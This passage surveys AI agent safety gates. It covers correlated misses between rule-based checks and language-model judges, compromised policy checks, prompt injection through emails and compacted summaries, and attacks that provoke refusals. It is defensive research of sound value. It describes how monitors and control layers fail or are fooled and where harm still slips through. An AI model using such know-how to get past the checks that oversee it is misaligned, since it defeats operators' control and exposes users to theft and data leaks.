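The policy check adds no protection against a transfer that breaks the $1,000 cap, because a sound kernel never lets one through. A second check helps when each check might miss a harm that the other catches. For example, the operator could give the kernel text patterns that detect card numbers in outgoing mail, while a language model checks the same messages for personal data. Neither is reliable alone, so the operator needs to know how often both miss the same leak.

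For two checks, A and B,

Pr(both miss) = Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses | A misses)

The last term is B's miss rate among the harmful proposals that A has already missed. If the checks' errors are *independent*, A missing a proposal doesn't change B's chance of missing it, so the last term is B's ordinary miss rate. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful proposals will together miss 1%. But if B misses everything that A misses, the pair still misses 10%, so B adds no protection.

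Designers often justify a stack of checks by multiplying the miss rates, which relies on the strong assumption that the checks fail independently. Two language models with similar training could both fail to flag "she starts chemotherapy on Monday" as personal, for the same reasons.

### Two pairs of checks

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks miss the same actions. The test set has 1,119 agent actions, written and labelled in advance. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 are acceptable and 180 deserve a warning. Yang left the warning group out of the error counts.

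The deterministic check compares the text of an action against 174 pattern-matching rules. It comes from AgentTrust, a gate Yang described earlier. The other four checks are language-model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang compared the checks' verdicts without running an agent, and no attacker adapted to the checks.

A mere warning counts as a miss, since the action would still run. The figures below treat an escalation as a catch.

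| Pair | Missed by each alone, of 560 | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 75 (13.4%) and 59 (10.5%) | 7.9 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 (10.5%) and 59 (10.5%) | 6.2 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |

The number of harmful actions missed by both the rules and Opus was close to what would be expected if their misses were independent. The two judges, Opus and Haiku, both missed almost five times as many as would be expected on the same assumption. Of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, the rules caught 52 and Haiku caught 30. Adding the rules to Opus was therefore more effective than adding Haiku, although the rules missed more than Haiku when each was tested alone.

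Haiku and Opus come from the same company, but judges from different companies also tended to miss the same actions. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on 431 of the actions that should be blocked. It shared misses with GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models about as strongly as the Claude models did with each other.

Some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang estimated that this shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess in joint misses, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted escalations. The data therefore can't show whether the judges also share a more specific weakness.

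### Counting equivalent layers

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each result into a number of equivalent independent layers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of the two checks, and let g = √(p₁p₂) be their geometric mean. If n independent checks each missed a share g of harmful actions, all of them would miss together at a rate of gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for n gives

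n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the rules and Opus, g = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.1188, so

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) ≈ 2.06

For Haiku and Opus, g ≈ 0.1054, so

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) ≈ 1.32

By this measure, the second judge added about a third as much protection as an independent layer would. The 2.06 is slightly above 2 because the pair had 7 joint misses, compared with the 7.9 expected if their misses were independent. That difference is well within chance, and the 95% confidence interval is 1.72 to 2.48.

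The count also has a floor. Two checks can't miss more actions together than the better one misses alone, so n can never fall below

ln(smaller miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 when both checks have the same miss rate, as Haiku and Opus do. It rises as the rates move apart, and is 1.06 for the rules and Opus. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Pairing it with a judge gives a floor of 1.83 to 1.88, so even complete overlap would count as nearly two layers, and the count means little without the floor beside it.

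Pairs that combined the rules with one judge came to 1.80 to 2.13 layers, and pairs of two judges came to 1.21 to 1.57.

### How far the result reaches

Yang didn't establish that the rules and the judges err independently. He set a standard for this in advance using the *odds ratio*, which compares the rules' odds of missing when the judge has missed with their odds when it hasn't. A ratio of 1 means no association. To pass, a pair's plausible range had to lie between 0.5 and 2, and none did. The range for the rules and GPT-5.5 was 0.31 to 10.02, which includes both a helpful negative association and a severe positive one.

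Pooling the figures may also hide a link, because the actions come from three collections on which the rules performed very differently. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of two collections, but one had been used to tune the rules, and the developers had added rules after cases in the other exposed gaps. In the third, an outside set about cloud services and software deployment, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). Each judge missed at most three of those 46.

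Most of the rules' misses therefore came from a collection where the judges did well, which makes the two kinds of check look less alike in the combined data. Within each collection, Yang found odds ratios between 1.74 and 3.96 for the rules and a judge. None differed significantly from 1, but all were in the direction of shared misses.

The 52.9% figure also shows that a check can be nearly independent of the other and still not help much. On actions like these, the rules would let through about half of what the other check missed.

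Yang then tried 558 risky scripts from RedCode-Exec, a collection by another team. Every check missed most of them, counting escalation as a miss. The rules missed 431, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On these scripts, the misses of each rules-and-judge pair were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

The study's rules are text patterns, so the result may not apply to a kernel that adds up payments or tracks permissions. The result also doesn't cover attackers who search for actions that both checks miss, and Yang warns against treating a count near 2 as protection from them.

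### When a check asks a human

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other check. It was easily the best judge if escalations count as catches, with 8 misses (1.4%), but only about as good as the others if they count as misses, with 55 (9.8%).

Whether escalations count as catches also affects how much GPT-5.5 seems to add to a stack. Of the 21 harmful actions that it caught and all three Claude judges missed, it blocked 13 and escalated 8. Yang lists five conclusions that changed depending on how escalations were counted, and in each case counting them as catches favoured GPT-5.5. With escalations counted as misses, the rules and one judge still came to more layers (between 1.86 and 2.09) than two judges did (between 1.22 and 1.44).

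The right figure depends on the human reviewer. If the reviewer refuses a share h of the harmful proposals that GPT-5.5 escalates, the miss rate is

(8 + 47 × (1 − h)) / 560

A reviewer who refuses 80% of them would bring it to 3.1%, but the 80% is invented because Yang had no data on reviewers. A gate that denies when nobody answers, as Parallax does, blocks a harmful action if its escalation goes unanswered, but it also blocks legitimate work that times out.

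### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

Developers usually report a check's miss rate when it works alone. An operator who already has one check would find it more useful to know what share of that check's misses the new one would catch. Yang measured this by forming the four possible groups of three judges and adding one more check to each. The table gives the number of harmful actions that all three judges missed and the added check stopped. Escalations count as misses, and the totals combine all four groups, so the same action can be counted more than once.

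| Added check | Miss rate alone | Further harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The same rules with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| The blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but added no protection to the stack. Almost all their new catches were in the outside collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those actions. The blocklist had by far the highest miss rate, but it stopped a few actions that three judges had let through.

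When escalations counted as catches, the rules had a smaller advantage over a fourth judge, at 31 actions against 21. Of those 31, 22 came from the one group without GPT-5.5. The operator therefore has to measure the whole gate on the same cases, with the escalation rule it will use.

### Tests with working agents

Yang's comparison can't show whether an agent still finishes its work after a check has denied something. Four other studies measured this by running agents, but each tested its checks separately, so none gives a result for a gate that requires both checks to allow an action.

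Three of them use τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a business, such as an airline or a shop, under a written company policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of failures on the airline tasks left the database wrong without any error message. They wrote four deterministic checks, including one that tests whether a customer's reservation qualifies for cancellation.

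With these checks in place, success on the 50 airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a check had denied an action. A forbidden cancellation would have made those tasks fail, so blocking it gave the agent a chance to recover.

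This benefit depends on the tools. In the shop tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test. Their gate also fails open, meaning that it allows an action when the check itself fails.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn the written policy into rules, which a program then enforces without a model. On the airline tasks, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it, measured against a separate, hand-written rule set. The agent also made fewer changes overall, 116 with the gate compared with 353 without it.

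Success on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could still be due to chance. The share of tasks the agent solved on all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. On the shop tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes, and the success rate hardly changed.

NOMOS handles missing information differently depending on the form of the rule. A rule that requires something, such as the customer's confirmation, blocks the action when that information is missing, but a rule that forbids an action under some condition lets it pass when the gate lacks the information to check the condition.

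Yu and colleagues also ran the gate on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Ray used. On its banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero across 288 attack runs. In eight of those runs, however, the agent still made a payment that the injected text had asked for, to a payee already in the account's history. Without an attack, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by 5.0 percentage points for travel, 8.3 for banking, 22.5 for office work and 76.2 for workplace chat. Several of the gate's rules require the user to have named the recipient or other target, so they block legitimate tasks in which the agent finds the target in something it reads.

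These AgentDojo results are also limited because Yu and colleagues supplied the policies themselves, as AgentDojo has no written ones. They also designed parts of the rule system with three of the four task sets in view, and wrote the adaptive attack they tested on the banking tasks.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules in Lean 4, which Tether also uses, and proved that the checking program's decisions match the rules' formal meaning. The gate blocks an action when information is missing or malformed. Across five Qwen models on τ²-bench, agents without the gate made at least 33 forbidden changes, and agents with it made none.

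The drop in task success depended on what information the agent received when the gate blocked a call. When the agent received only a notice that the call hadn't run, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, a small but statistically significant loss. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The hints also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated forbidden calls less often.

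On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission only to read, so the share of harmless tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks rarely require agents to change anything, and there the gate cut the attack success rate from 55.1% to 2.4% with almost no drop in harmless tasks completed. The fall from 57.9% to 5.9% therefore overstates how well a gate could block attacks while permitting ordinary work.

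*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two halves of a two-check gate. A simulated customer tries to talk a shop's agent into a forbidden action and adapts to its replies. The two defences are Tool-Guard, which applies deterministic tests to each proposed change, and Policy-Guard, a language model that reads the whole conversation and the policy. If Policy-Guard's verification goes wrong, it allows the action.

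On average across six models, agents failed 39.3% of the attack tasks without a defence, 30.9% with Tool-Guard and 29.9% with Policy-Guard. These rates count both harm and lost work, because an agent failed a task if it took a forbidden action or didn't reach the safe outcome. That outcome could include a legitimate alternative that the customer finally asked for.

A second score gives credit for refusing an attack in proportion to the agent's success on related legitimate tasks. It rose from 54.7% to 63.3% with Tool-Guard but only to 56.8% with Policy-Guard. Policy-Guard, which read the conversation, stopped slightly more attacks, but the agent completed less legitimate work with it.

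Hashemi Rad and colleagues didn't test the two defences together. The combined failure rate would stay near 30% if both defences stopped almost all the same attacks, and would fall to about 21% if they stopped entirely different ones. This range is rough because a second source of denials could change what the agent and the customer do next.

| Study | Checks tested | Task success without and with the check | When a check fails |
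|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | One set of deterministic checks | 29.6% and 42.0%, airline | The call runs |
| Yu and colleagues | One deterministic gate | 39.2% and 47.6%, airline; 52.4% and 50.2%, shop | If a fact is missing, requirements block and prohibitions let the call pass |
| Sankar and colleagues | One deterministic gate | 72.7% and 70.9% with hints, τ²-bench | The gate denies the call |
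| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | A deterministic guard and a language-model guard, separately | Not directly comparable, since the failure rate also counts forbidden actions | The language-model guard lets the call run |

There is less evidence on combined checks. AuthGuard-R's trials tested two gates together, but only on a handful of actions written for the purpose. When Aljumaily and colleagues added a learned detector to their deterministic monitor, they also began marking untrusted text, so it is unclear how much the detector itself contributed.

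### False blocks add up

A conjunctive gate stops an acceptable proposal if either check objects. With independent errors and false-block rates of 4% and 5%, the combined rate is

1 − (0.96 × 0.95) = 0.088

or 8.8%. If both checks wrongly blocked the same proposals as far as possible, the rate would be 5%, and if they never overlapped, it would be 9%. Differences between checks therefore have a price. Checks that rarely share misses protect better, but if they also rarely share false blocks, the operator pays for nearly all of both.

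False-block rates matter more when a task has many steps. If a task needs ten acceptable proposals and false blocks occur independently, an 8.8% rate interrupts 60% of tasks at least once, compared with 34% for the 4% check alone. The agent may find another way to complete an interrupted task, but each denial is another point where it can fail.

On the 379 acceptable actions in Yang's study, Haiku raised 18 false alarms (4.7%), Opus 16 (4.2%) and Sonnet 4 (1.1%). The rules raised 17 (6.9%) on a subset of 246 acceptable actions. Each of the four main judges raised at most one of those 17, so adding any judge to the rules would add nearly all of that judge's false alarms to the total.

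The DeepSeek judge also raised 17 false alarms on the 246 actions, including 6 that the rules raised too. Those 6 were all harmless commands that look like data theft or probing. A gate that stopped every action that either the judge or the rules flagged would have stopped 28 acceptable actions, or 11.4%.

Ray's trade-off between misses and false blocks also appeared when Yang tested two versions of the same judge. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised 4 false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms, a fifth of all acceptable actions. Yang also delivered the cases differently in the two tests, so the model version may not explain the whole difference.

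An operator may not notice when a provider switches models. In Yang's main test, the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, and in 36 of those the only sign was the field naming the model that wrote each reply. A gate should log that field with every verdict, because a different model can have different error rates.

A deterministic gate can also block a tool because it can't predict what the tool will do. In the attack runs on DTap, 13% of the calls that Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped used such tools, including general shell commands. Because this figure comes only from attack runs, it isn't a false-block rate, but the gate would also block those tools when there is no attack. None of these rates covers an attacker who provokes false blocks to stop the agent from working.

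### Delay and the work of writing rules

The language model causes almost all the delay. Yu and colleagues' deterministic gate took an average of 3 microseconds per decision. A simulated airline task took 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 without it. When they replaced the gate with a language model that read the conversation before every change, a task took 37.1 seconds, 74% longer than with the gate, and the 250 runs needed 347 extra model calls. Task success was about the same.

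A gate with both checks would therefore take roughly as long as the language model alone.

Sankar and colleagues avoid one possible delay by checking their proofs when they build the policy, so the gate doesn't need to prove anything for each call. Their figure of 2 milliseconds is for a separate search, run after the episodes, that looks for a permitted version of a denied call, so it doesn't measure the delay the gate adds.

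Writing the rules also takes skilled work. Sankar and colleagues' policies for τ²-bench have 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean and cover only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. For DTap, the team also had to describe the inputs and effects of 199 tools.

A short rule can still be wrong. One of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues wrote tests changes to a passenger's baggage. It denied 42 calls in their audit, and 40 of those calls were part of the correct solution to the task. The cancellation check was right all 161 times and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Removing the baggage check from a larger set of five checks raised task success by three points.

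Yu and colleagues found that rules written by a language model often fail if nobody checks them. From the airline policy, the model produced 79 candidate rules, and 29 of them had structural faults. In the shop policy, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Automatic tests repaired or removed such rules, and after merging duplicates, the compiler kept 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. In an experiment without these tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

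The tests don't need a language model, but people have to prepare the list of conditions that the rules may use. A rule can also pass every structural test and still have the wrong meaning. In a telecom policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. In the runs that had completed their task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

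Rule sets can share errors, just as judges do. On the airline tasks, the hand-written rules matched all 228 refusals that the compiled rules would have made. Yet both sets stopped holders of the cheapest tickets from changing only their cabin, which the policy allows. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by having a language model review refusals using the full conversation and the policy, then checking the ones it flagged as wrong against the records.

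## What protection is left when the policy check is compromised?

A miss rate describes a check that runs as its developers intended, even if misleading input fools it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) distinguishes a fooled check from a *compromised check*, which may behave in any way. An attacker could compromise a check by taking over the server that runs it, replacing the model's weights or stealing the key that signs its verdicts.

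An attacker who wants to fool a check has to find an input that it misclassifies, and testing gives some idea of how hard that is. Those test results don't apply once the check is compromised, because the attacker then chooses every verdict.

A verdict cannot send money by itself, so a compromised check that allows everything causes harm only if the agent also proposes something harmful, whether by mistake or because of an email containing injected instructions. The exception is a gate that accepts "modify" verdicts, since whoever controls the check can then change a harmless action into a harmful one.

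### What the attacker gains in each case

| What the attacker can do | What the gate emits | What is left of the kernel's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Make the policy check allow everything | Exactly what the kernel permits | All of it |
| Make the policy check deny everything | Nothing | All of it, but the agent gets no work done |
| Choose each of the policy check's verdicts | A selection of what the kernel permits | All of it |
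| Supply facts that the kernel relies on | Whatever the kernel permits on false facts | Only the rules that don't use those facts |
| Write the kernel's rules | Whatever the new rules permit | None, unless the attacker can only tighten them |
| Use the kernel's credentials | Actions may bypass the gate altogether | None for anything those credentials authorise |
| Control the kernel itself | Anything the kernel's credentials authorise | None |

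The top three rows follow from the soundness proof, which makes no assumption about the policy check's verdicts. If the policy check allows everything, the overlap A_P(s) ∩ A_K(s) is A_K(s). If it denies everything, the overlap is empty. An attacker who chooses each verdict can block a genuine invoice so that a fraudulent one uses up the day's allowance, but the total stays within the cap.

The proof also assumes that the facts are correct, so they must not come from a compromised policy check. If the kernel took the date from the policy check's server, a false date would reset every daily total. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a gate that checks permissions when an action takes effect. Its trusted adapters get each fact directly from the service responsible for it, and the agent can't alter what they receive. The guarantee still doesn't cover dishonest services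 or relevant facts that the policy leaves out.

Running totals need the same protection. *AID-Guard* (2026) assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and its sub-agents, can send competing requests at the same time and can crash processes. Its design therefore keeps quotas in a trusted store. The prototype also trusts the machine that holds the store, so a compromised policy check with write access to that machine's database could undo the protection.

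Some rules depend on facts that only a model can supply. Suppose the kernel enforces rule 1, the ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, by reading a label that a classifier attaches to each message. If a compromised classifier labels the payslips harmless, the kernel will apply the rule correctly and still release them. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places such classifiers outside the trusted part of the system. In that design, deterministic enforcement ensures that the kernel acts correctly on the label it receives, but doesn't ensure that the label is accurate.

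An attacker may also be able to change the rules through an action the gate allows. If the cap is stored in a settings file and the agent is allowed to edit files, one edit can raise the cap to $1 million. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) excludes this case from its guarantee, along with any other in which the policy authorises changes to itself or to the monitor's running state.

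*CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for linking several security controls, gives each key a single role. An attacker who steals one stage's key can impersonate that stage but still has to satisfy the others. If the attacker steals a root key, which can start a chain of authorisations, every guarantee that depends on it fails. In the email assistant, the policy check's key should sign only policy verdicts.

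A compromised policy check can also leak data without any proposal reaching the gate, because it has to read the emails it judges. *SecureClaw* (2026) lists exposure of the data sent for judgement as a consequence of a compromised policy service. The operator can limit this risk by giving the policy check only the data it needs and no outside connection except to the gate.

If the kernel is compromised, the policy check can't stop a payment, because the kernel holds the bank's key and can send one without consulting it. The formula P ∧ K hides this by treating the two checks alike. *SecureClaw* likewise concludes that authorisation fails completely if an attacker controls its executor, the only component that can carry out an action. An operator could move the bank's key to a separate adapter that requires a signature from each check, but then the adapter would have to be small and trustworthy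 instead.

In an optional version of SecureClaw, two evaluators jointly compute a single authorisation decision, so the second machine does not add a second check. One malicious evaluator can corrupt the decision even if the other is honest. In a gate where both checks must allow an action, the honest check could still deny it.

### The worst day for the email assistant

If an attacker controls both the assistant and its policy check but the kernel is intact, Rule 1 no longer holds. The assistant can send last month's payslips to anyone, and no kernel rule limits how many emails it sends. Rules 2 and 3 still hold, so no recipient gets more than $1,000 in a day, and nothing leaves after the user revokes access.

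Rule 2 limits the amount per recipient but not the number of recipients. Suppose the operator adds a kernel rule that allows transfers only to 20 approved payees. The most that can leave the account in one day is

20 × $1,000 = $20,000

Without such a list, the attacker could send $1,000 to each of 500 accounts and take $500,000. The kernel's rules would not cap the total loss, which would be limited only by the account's balance.

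The $20,000 applies to a calendar day. Since the totals reset at midnight, the attacker could send $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent that. With *n* payees, a cap of *c* each and *d* calendar days before the user revokes access, the loss is at most

n × c × d

which comes to $60,000 if the user takes three days to notice. An overall limit of $3,000 a day would reduce that to $9,000. The attacker's own gain may be smaller, because the money can go only to approved payees and some of it may be owed to them. All these figures assume that the list of payees and the user's revocation reach the kernel without passing through the policy check.

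The kernel's rules therefore have to keep harm to an acceptable level on their own. Before deployment, the operator can assume the policy check allows everything and ask whether the most harm the assistant could still do in a day is acceptable. If it isn't, the kernel needs a lower cap, a shorter list of payees or a crude rule for email, such as no attachments to unapproved addresses. Stricter rules also block more legitimate work. With a cap of $300, for example, the assistant couldn't pay the electrician's $400 invoice until the user raised the cap.

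Zou and colleagues raise this question about AgentKernel, whose trusted part includes two language-model classifiers. They prioritize either relying less on these classifiers or proving that the deterministic layers give enough protection without them. *AgentCap* (2026), which gives agents signed permissions for particular actions, acknowledges that its review tools can't make up for a policy that permits too much.

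### Rules a model can add but not remove

Fixed rules can't anticipate every task, and a model often has the information needed for a more specific rule. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied instruction files for coding agents in 64 software projects. They found 1,361 policies, such as "run tests before committing", and judged that a computer could observe compliance with 1,127 of them. Of these, 73.6% depended on details of the project or task, such as which command runs the tests.

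ActPlane lets the agent supply those details by writing rules of its own, which a program in the operating-system kernel enforces. Each agent's processes belong to a *domain*, and the domains form a tree. For a domain D,

policy(D) = policy(parent of D) + local rules of D

An agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents, but it can't remove, disable or weaken the rules it inherits from higher up. An action must satisfy both the inherited and the local rules, so a local rule can only shrink the set of permitted actions. If an attacker controls the agent while it writes its rules, the worst outcome is that the agent adds none, and the inherited rules still apply.

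This works only if every addition is a restriction, which is harder to ensure when rules have exceptions. Suppose an inherited rule blocks a commit unless the tests have run, and ActPlane uses a label to record that they have. An agent that could create this label would satisfy the exception without running any tests. A checker inside the operating-system kernel therefore rejects any addition that could satisfy an inherited exception. Similarly, if a payment rule forbids transfers above $500 unless they are urgent, a model that decides what counts as urgent can loosen the rule.

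ActPlane gives higher authority to every rule loaded before the agent starts, whether a person or another model wrote it. This prevents later tampering, but mistaken rules get the same protection.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a safety benchmark. Before the agent began each task, a separate model wrote rules based on the task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). In the other 28, the harm was in a message or a file's contents, or it happened inside a service that ActPlane doesn't observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks the agent had completed safely without it.

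The rule-writing model had an advantage in this test because the tasks themselves called for the unsafe action, and their descriptions often named the files or commands involved. The model wouldn't have that information about an instruction injected later. The guarantee for inherited rules doesn't depend on this benchmark, but it assumes that the attacker hasn't compromised the operating-system kernel. In separate speed tests, ActPlane added 1.9% to 8.4% to running time.

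### Policies written for each task

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the whole policy for each task, and a program then enforces it. A fixed policy that permits transfers could let an attacker steal money through the assistant while it summarises an inbox, but one that forbids transfers would stop it from paying the electrician. Sapien could permit only reading for the inbox task. For the payment, it could let the assistant read the invoice and then make one transfer of the invoiced amount to that electrician.

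Sapien has no fixed rules above the policy that the model writes, and Tiffany and colleagues consider a policy under an attacker's control "equivalent to no policy at all". They therefore show the policy-writing model only the user's request and the tools' documentation, not the emails or web pages that the agent reads.

Some requests make this separation impossible. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the model can't write the full policy until the agent has fetched the list. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it from the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to delegate to that list.

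Sapien can also use a model to check a narrow condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. This check can only restrict what the rest of the policy permits. An attacker who fools the model gets past that check, but the policy still fixes the recipient and the order of steps.

For the security test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had fully hijacked the agent and fooled every such judge. They also assumed that any part of a policy written from attacker-controlled text would permit everything. They then examined whether each policy allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. This resembles testing a kernel's rules with the policy check removed, except that Tiffany and colleagues trusted the model that writes the policy.

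The comparison was a simpler policy that lists the tools allowed for each task:

| Benchmark | Attack cases | Ruled out by a list of tools | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

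Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attack cases misuse tools that the user's task needs, so a list of tools can't rule out many of them. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attack goals themselves, so the percentages are shares of those goals and don't estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

They sorted the attacks that remained possible into three classes:

- *Harm that depends on meaning.* This class made up 82.1% of the remaining cases on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. Usually the harm lay in text the agent wrote, and in other cases the user had delegated to an untrusted source.
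- *Reading that the policy left open.* To avoid blocking honest exploration, Sapien often doesn't restrict what the agent may read. This accounted for 16.1% of the remaining cases on AgentDojo, where one attack goal was simply to make the agent visit a particular web address.
- *Imprecise policies.* In 1.8% of the remaining cases on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, the model could have written a tighter policy but didn't. One policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who the new recipient could be.

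A kernel with a fixed list of payees would have blocked that last change unless the new recipient was already on the list. If Sapien were the policy check in a two-check gate, a badly written policy could expose the user only to actions the kernel permits.

Across the four models, agents with a policy completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without one. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with a policy instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took time.

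### Protecting the policy writer's input

Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer gets harder in a long session. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the software *compacts* it by having a model summarise the earlier turns, and the session continues from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex, and each time the software inserted the summary as a user message.

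A summary can undermine systems that derive permissions from the user's latest message. It may repeat text from documents, which the policy writer then treats as the user's own words. This can happen without any component malfunctioning or coming under the attacker's control.

Fei and colleagues tested this with Progent, an earlier system that derives a policy from the user's request. In their sessions, the user gave the landlord's account number, and the agent then read a notice that gave a different one. After compaction reduced the conversation to a summary, the user asked to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary permitted payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or 59% of cases with a second policy-writing model. With either model, policies written from the user's own words never permitted that payment.

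Better summaries can't fully solve the problem. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. For any system that sees the text but has no separate information about who wrote it, Fei and colleagues prove that

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the texts that the system receives in the two situations. It is 0 if the texts are indistinguishable and 1 if the system can always tell them apart. The same text must lead to the same decision, so a system that accepts 90% of legitimate records also accepts 90% of perfect imitations.

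Their solution gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary. The policy writer receives only the user's messages, which trusted code tags on arrival and copies unchanged across each compaction. Before releasing them, a gate makes three checks:

1. Every message has a valid tag, which excludes forgeries.
2. The messages match a signed list in their original order, which excludes old messages that someone has replayed.
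3. No message is missing, so an attacker can't hide a cancellation.

If any check fails, the policy writer doesn't run and the agent isn't allowed to call any tools. Fei and colleagues prove that the policy writer receives either the user's complete messages or nothing, as long as the attacker can't access the keys and counters. The attacker can therefore prevent a policy from being written but can't influence its contents.

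In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded when the policy came from the summary. With the gate, none succeeded while the agent read the summary. Fei and colleagues also ran eight kinds of adaptive attack against the gate, and in 608 trials it released no false or incomplete input. They ran these tests on replayed benchmark sessions and haven't yet built the gate into a deployed product.

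The protection covers only what the user states. If the request is "pay the account on the invoice", a forged invoice can still supply the account number unless something authenticates the invoice. In five or six of the 40 episodes, depending on where the software placed the summary, the policy would have allowed the attacker's action because the user hadn't specified a recipient.

An operator could avoid compaction's effect by writing the policy once, at the start of the session. But in tests with two tasks per session and no attack, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions under a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 when each request got its own policy.

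### When the attacker wants a refusal

If a gate fails closed, an attacker can also try to stop the assistant, which may be easier than stealing from it. Zanolini considers both kinds of error, where an attacker fools checks into approving a bad action or into blocking a good one. A rule for combining verdicts is *safe* if it never releases a bad action and *live* if it never blocks a good one. Requiring every check to approve is the safest rule but also the easiest to stall, since one wrong denial blocks a good action.

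Let M be the set of all checks. Let A be any set of checks that an attacker can fool together into approving a bad action, and R any set that an attacker can fool together into blocking a good one. If every check judges the same factual question, a rule that is both safe and live exists exactly when

A ∪ R ≠ M for every such A and R

If an attack makes the checks in R block a good action, only the remaining checks can approve it, so a live rule has to accept their approval. But if they all belong to some set A, an attacker can also make them approve a bad action, and the rule would release that action too.

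The email assistant can't satisfy this condition for rule 1. The kernel is in A because it has no rule against leaking payslips and so approves the email. If an attacker can make the policy check block harmless emails, the policy check is in R, and the kernel and policy check together make up the whole gate. A gate that needed only the kernel's approval would still let harmless emails through, but it would also release the payslips. The conjunctive gate protects the payslips, but such an attacker can use it to block harmless emails.

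Adding checks can provide both properties. In the simplest case, where any *b* checks may be compromised, any *a* others can be fooled only into approving and any *r* only into blocking, the gate needs at least

a + r + 2b + 1

checks. To withstand one compromised check, it needs three. The operator could replace the policy check with three, require two of them to approve, and keep the kernel's veto. One compromised policy check could then neither release nor stop an email alone, provided that the other two judge it correctly.

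That last condition fails if the checks can be fooled together. Zanolini tested this on simulated payments with 12 checks, pairing each of four small language models with each of three independent sources of evidence. Checks that read the same evidence tended to approve the same bad payments, and sharing a source mattered more than sharing a model family. Yang found that models share misses even without an attacker.

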